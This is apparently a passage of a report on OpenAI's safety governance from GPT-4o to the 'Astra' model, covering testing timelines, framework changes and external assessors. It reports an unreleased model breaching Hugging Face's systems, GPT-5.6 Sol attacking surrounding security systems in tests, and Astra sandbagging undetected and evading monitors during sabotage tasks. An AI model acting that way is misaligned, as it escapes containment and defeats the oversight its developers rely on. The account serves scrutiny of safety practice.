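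GPT-4o's voice was rated Low for persuasion risk. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by a human, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a human.

Most of the other results were far from alarming. OpenAI gave the model 172 hacking exercises that required finding text hidden in deliberately vulnerable systems. With ten attempts at each, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps. For biological threats, OpenAI compared experts and novices who had only the internet with others who used GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse. It judged the extra help too small for a Medium rating.

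Two outside organisations also examined GPT-4o. METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, found no significant increase in this ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model could deceive its overseers, thought the model was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". Both did their work after OpenAI had released the text version, so neither could have influenced the decision to release it.

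In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its own tests, compressing them into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on members of the safety team to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion but not that the tests were done in a week. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the paper that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had prepared by holding practice runs and booking human evaluators in several cities. In April, it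 had also agreed with Murati that if the tests showed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

The plan makes the rush look less reckless, and it fits OpenAI's statement that it tested the model throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. If the earlier versions were close to the finished one and scored far below High, a week of final checks could be enough. The published results suggest that the scores were that low. A model that fails every college-level hacking exercise is far from able to attack well-defended systems unaided, and even staff unhappy with the process had expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI very probably reached the right answer under its own rule.

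The rush did more damage to the review of the test results than to the tests themselves. The Preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The group's job was to question the evidence before leadership acted on it, and the fixed launch date gave it less chance to do so. That mattered little for GPT-4o but could matter a great deal for a model close to High. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Washington Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies. Outsiders learned about GPT-4o's shortened schedule only because insiders talked to a newspaper.

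The member of the Preparedness team told the paper that the team was rethinking its whole approach and had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. OpenAI had made much the same promise in the May 2024 post, where it wrote of adding time for safety testing before major launches. The post did not mention that OpenAI had just put GPT-4o through its final tests in a week.

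## What became of the promises

OpenAI first kept the vaguest promise in its May 2024 post, which was to share more "in the coming weeks". Its board formed a Safety and Security Committee a week later. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promises on testing time and security. OpenAI replaced the release rule within a year.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Four directors led the committee when it began on 28 May 2024: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of OpenAI's technical leaders also had seats, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards and report to the full board. The company would then publish the recommendations it adopted.

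Altman's membership was an obvious weakness. He would have helped to oversee his own release decisions, alongside five people who worked for him.

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns.

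The board could already reverse a release decision under the 2023 framework, so the new power to delay a release adds less than it seems to. But a delay is a milder step than overruling the chief executive, so directors may be more willing to take it. The committee still depends on executives for most of its information. When OpenAI held back a model in 2026, it didn't mention the committee in its public explanations, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee was involved.

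### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months. Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. GPT-4's testers had been given six months, and one of them told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

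Days later OpenAI made the same argument in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Because it now released models more often, it would run automated tests on every model the framework covered. It would add slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when the Safety Advisory Group wanted more evidence.

That is a fair answer for tests that only need repeating. Automation helps much less with the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. OpenAI had also promised in May 2024 to add time, and was now defending its decision to take less.

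The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the model it released. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This answers the complaint for outside testing of o3, but it doesn't show how long the assessors had to do their tests.

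Access has improved. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's final checkpoint, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and a version without the usual guardrails. METR began testing GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version.

The clearest case of OpenAI adding time came in August 2026, when it delayed parts of the development and release of a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards. The company therefore kept the promise for its most alarming model, but broke it for o3 if the Financial Times was right. When Robinson resigned that autumn, he complained about the sprint between launches, which suggests that Astra's slower pace had not become normal.

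### Security against states

OpenAI has published much about its security since May 2024, but nothing that would let an outsider judge whether it could withstand an attack by a sophisticated state. In September 2024 it announced tighter internal divisions of information and more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. The 2025 framework goes further, requiring controls for any model of High capability, including encryption, strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits with public summaries of the main results.

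These are sensible measures, and many are ordinary good practice at large technology companies. The list refers to "external and internal adversaries" without setting a standard for defending against states, which have far more money and patience than ordinary criminals. OpenAI might reasonably keep the details secret, but it could still have an independent auditor say publicly whether its defences meet such a standard.

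During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had failed to contain a model, which doesn't show that a state could steal one. Isolation and strict access limits help prevent both, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring every training and inference run in which models used tools. The company then expanded the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

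Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must account for how the company handled the breach, because safety and security is the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. The group says state attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI in this area when the company restructured.

### The Seoul pledge and the outside assessors

OpenAI had met the firmest of its Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework, before it signed. Its record on the softer commitments is mixed. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI listed its risk categories and restated its limits on release and development, but it didn't explain how it had chosen the thresholds, which the Seoul text required. The 2025 framework, published two months later, does better. It sets out five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks it: the harm must be plausible,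 measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also describes the harm that each threshold is meant to guard against.

On transparency, OpenAI cited the system cards it had published for six models and products. But some products came out before their cards. GPT-4o's card came three months after launch, according to the dates in OpenAI's own list. Deep research was already in use when OpenAI promised to publish its card before widening access.

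The progress report was stronger on outside involvement. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the American and British institutes had tested o1-preview and o1, two models trained to reason at length. METR and Apollo Research had also tested OpenAI's models.

But OpenAI kept considerable control over what outsiders could publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this itself. Readers had no way to know whether OpenAI had changed the findings, though the approval requirement doesn't mean that it did.

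In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Altman made a much better promise, vowing to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Ten days later, the company set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but it is harder to justify when assessors find that a company's tests are poor.

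On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception; its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked much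 like contract work.

Apollo's publication terms improve on METR's earlier ones. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

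Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". A year earlier, OpenAI had similarly written in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessment helps "protect against blind spots". OpenAI responded to the criticism that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

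*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the governance institute GovAI, offered a rough standard. It recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate problems. The assessments were to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's pilots cover monitoring and alignment, but none has security controls as its main subject, which is a strange gap so soon after the Hugging Face breach. The pilots also last six weeks or four months, so they are not continuous. Mowshowitz was pleased that the programme existed and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but he concluded, correctly on the published terms, that it fell short of what Altman had promised.

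### The 2025 framework

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using the post-mitigation score, on which the release rule in the May 2024 post depended. It kept the terms "High" and "Critical" but now uses them differently, so the two versions are easy to misread side by side.

| | Beta framework, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels describe | Risk, scored before and after safeguards | What a model can do, tested with its refusals almost entirely removed |
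| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Categories | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical, AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | For models at High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | High or below after safeguards | For models at Critical, safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

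A model rated "High" under the 2025 version is roughly equivalent to one with a High *pre-mitigation* score under the 2023 version. Under either version, OpenAI could release such a model once it had added good enough safeguards, so releasing one does not by itself break the 2023 rule.

OpenAI had a good reason for the change. Retesting the protected model, which it now called a "flawed approach", had never suited safeguards such as restricted access. Under the new version, OpenAI is to identify each route to severe harm, match it with safeguards, and gather evidence that they work. The decision-making chain is largely unchanged.

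The phrase "sufficiently minimize" sets no measurable threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as bringing stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But OpenAI generally hadn't stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He was right, because two honest people could apply the phrase to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

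OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, conceded that they could be called non-functional, but he valued them as a scale for comparing models that were not yet close to dangerous. He was more critical of the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI said didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above Low. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of influence operations. It has since included a related risk, "harmful manipulation", in a separate framework written to meet Californian and European legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

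The most disputable addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area where a rival has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, such as one that gives novices real help with biological weapons. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

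There is a sensible argument for this clause. If people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and mostly inconvenience honest users. But OpenAI judges all the conditions itself, and its safeguards may still be weak even if they are stronger than those of the least careful company. Several developers could also each weaken their safeguards in ways that look harmless alone but have a large combined effect. The release rule in the May 2024 post had no such exception. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main announcements about Astra, the model that strained the framework most.

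### Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Critical means, roughly, that a model can attack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

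OpenAI had also stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, including some of Astra's training, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI released the model two days later.

OpenAI gave Astra substantial safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring to supplement the model's refusals. The company also built a test designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to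 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities and warned that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI also disclosed a weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. Even so, the results weaken one of the protections OpenAI was relying on.

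The May 2024 rule concerned risk *after* safeguards, so OpenAI could have released Astra under it, even as a Critical model, if the safeguards had brought the score down to Medium. Nobody can say whether they did, because OpenAI no longer produces that score. A model that still answers 8.5% of the requests in a jailbreak test might not have passed, although the outer layers of protection would stop some of what gets through.

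The 2025 framework is the fairer test, and OpenAI's record against it is weaker. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it released Astra. Smaller-scale training continued during August, and the large run restarted four days before the formal designation.

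OpenAI can argue that it had specified the standard, since it published many of its new requirements on 18 August and restarted the large run only after putting them in place. The framework doesn't specify where the standard must appear, and "expect" is weaker than "promise". But for High models the framework contains pages of controls, the claims that OpenAI must support and possible ways to test them, and it has no equivalent for Critical models. OpenAI did slow down, which was the purpose of the rule, and by its own account it did so at great cost. But it was still working out the standard when it already had the dangerous model, and the expected update would have prevented that.

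### The Preparedness team and the missing rewrite

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, covered the same report, so Dent's article is not independent confirmation. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin updated hers.

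Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now lead the work on particular risks. They mostly disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI was still testing for catastrophic risks, since it reached its first conclusion about Astra about a week after the supposed closure. The more serious worry is that no single group may now see all the evidence. The 2025 framework wouldn't prevent this, because it gives the Preparedness team no duties by name, whereas the beta version had put that team in charge of testing.

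OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the plan as a rewrite. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explained its safeguards from training to release. By early December, three months after releasing its first Critical model, OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework and was still operating under the April 2025 version.
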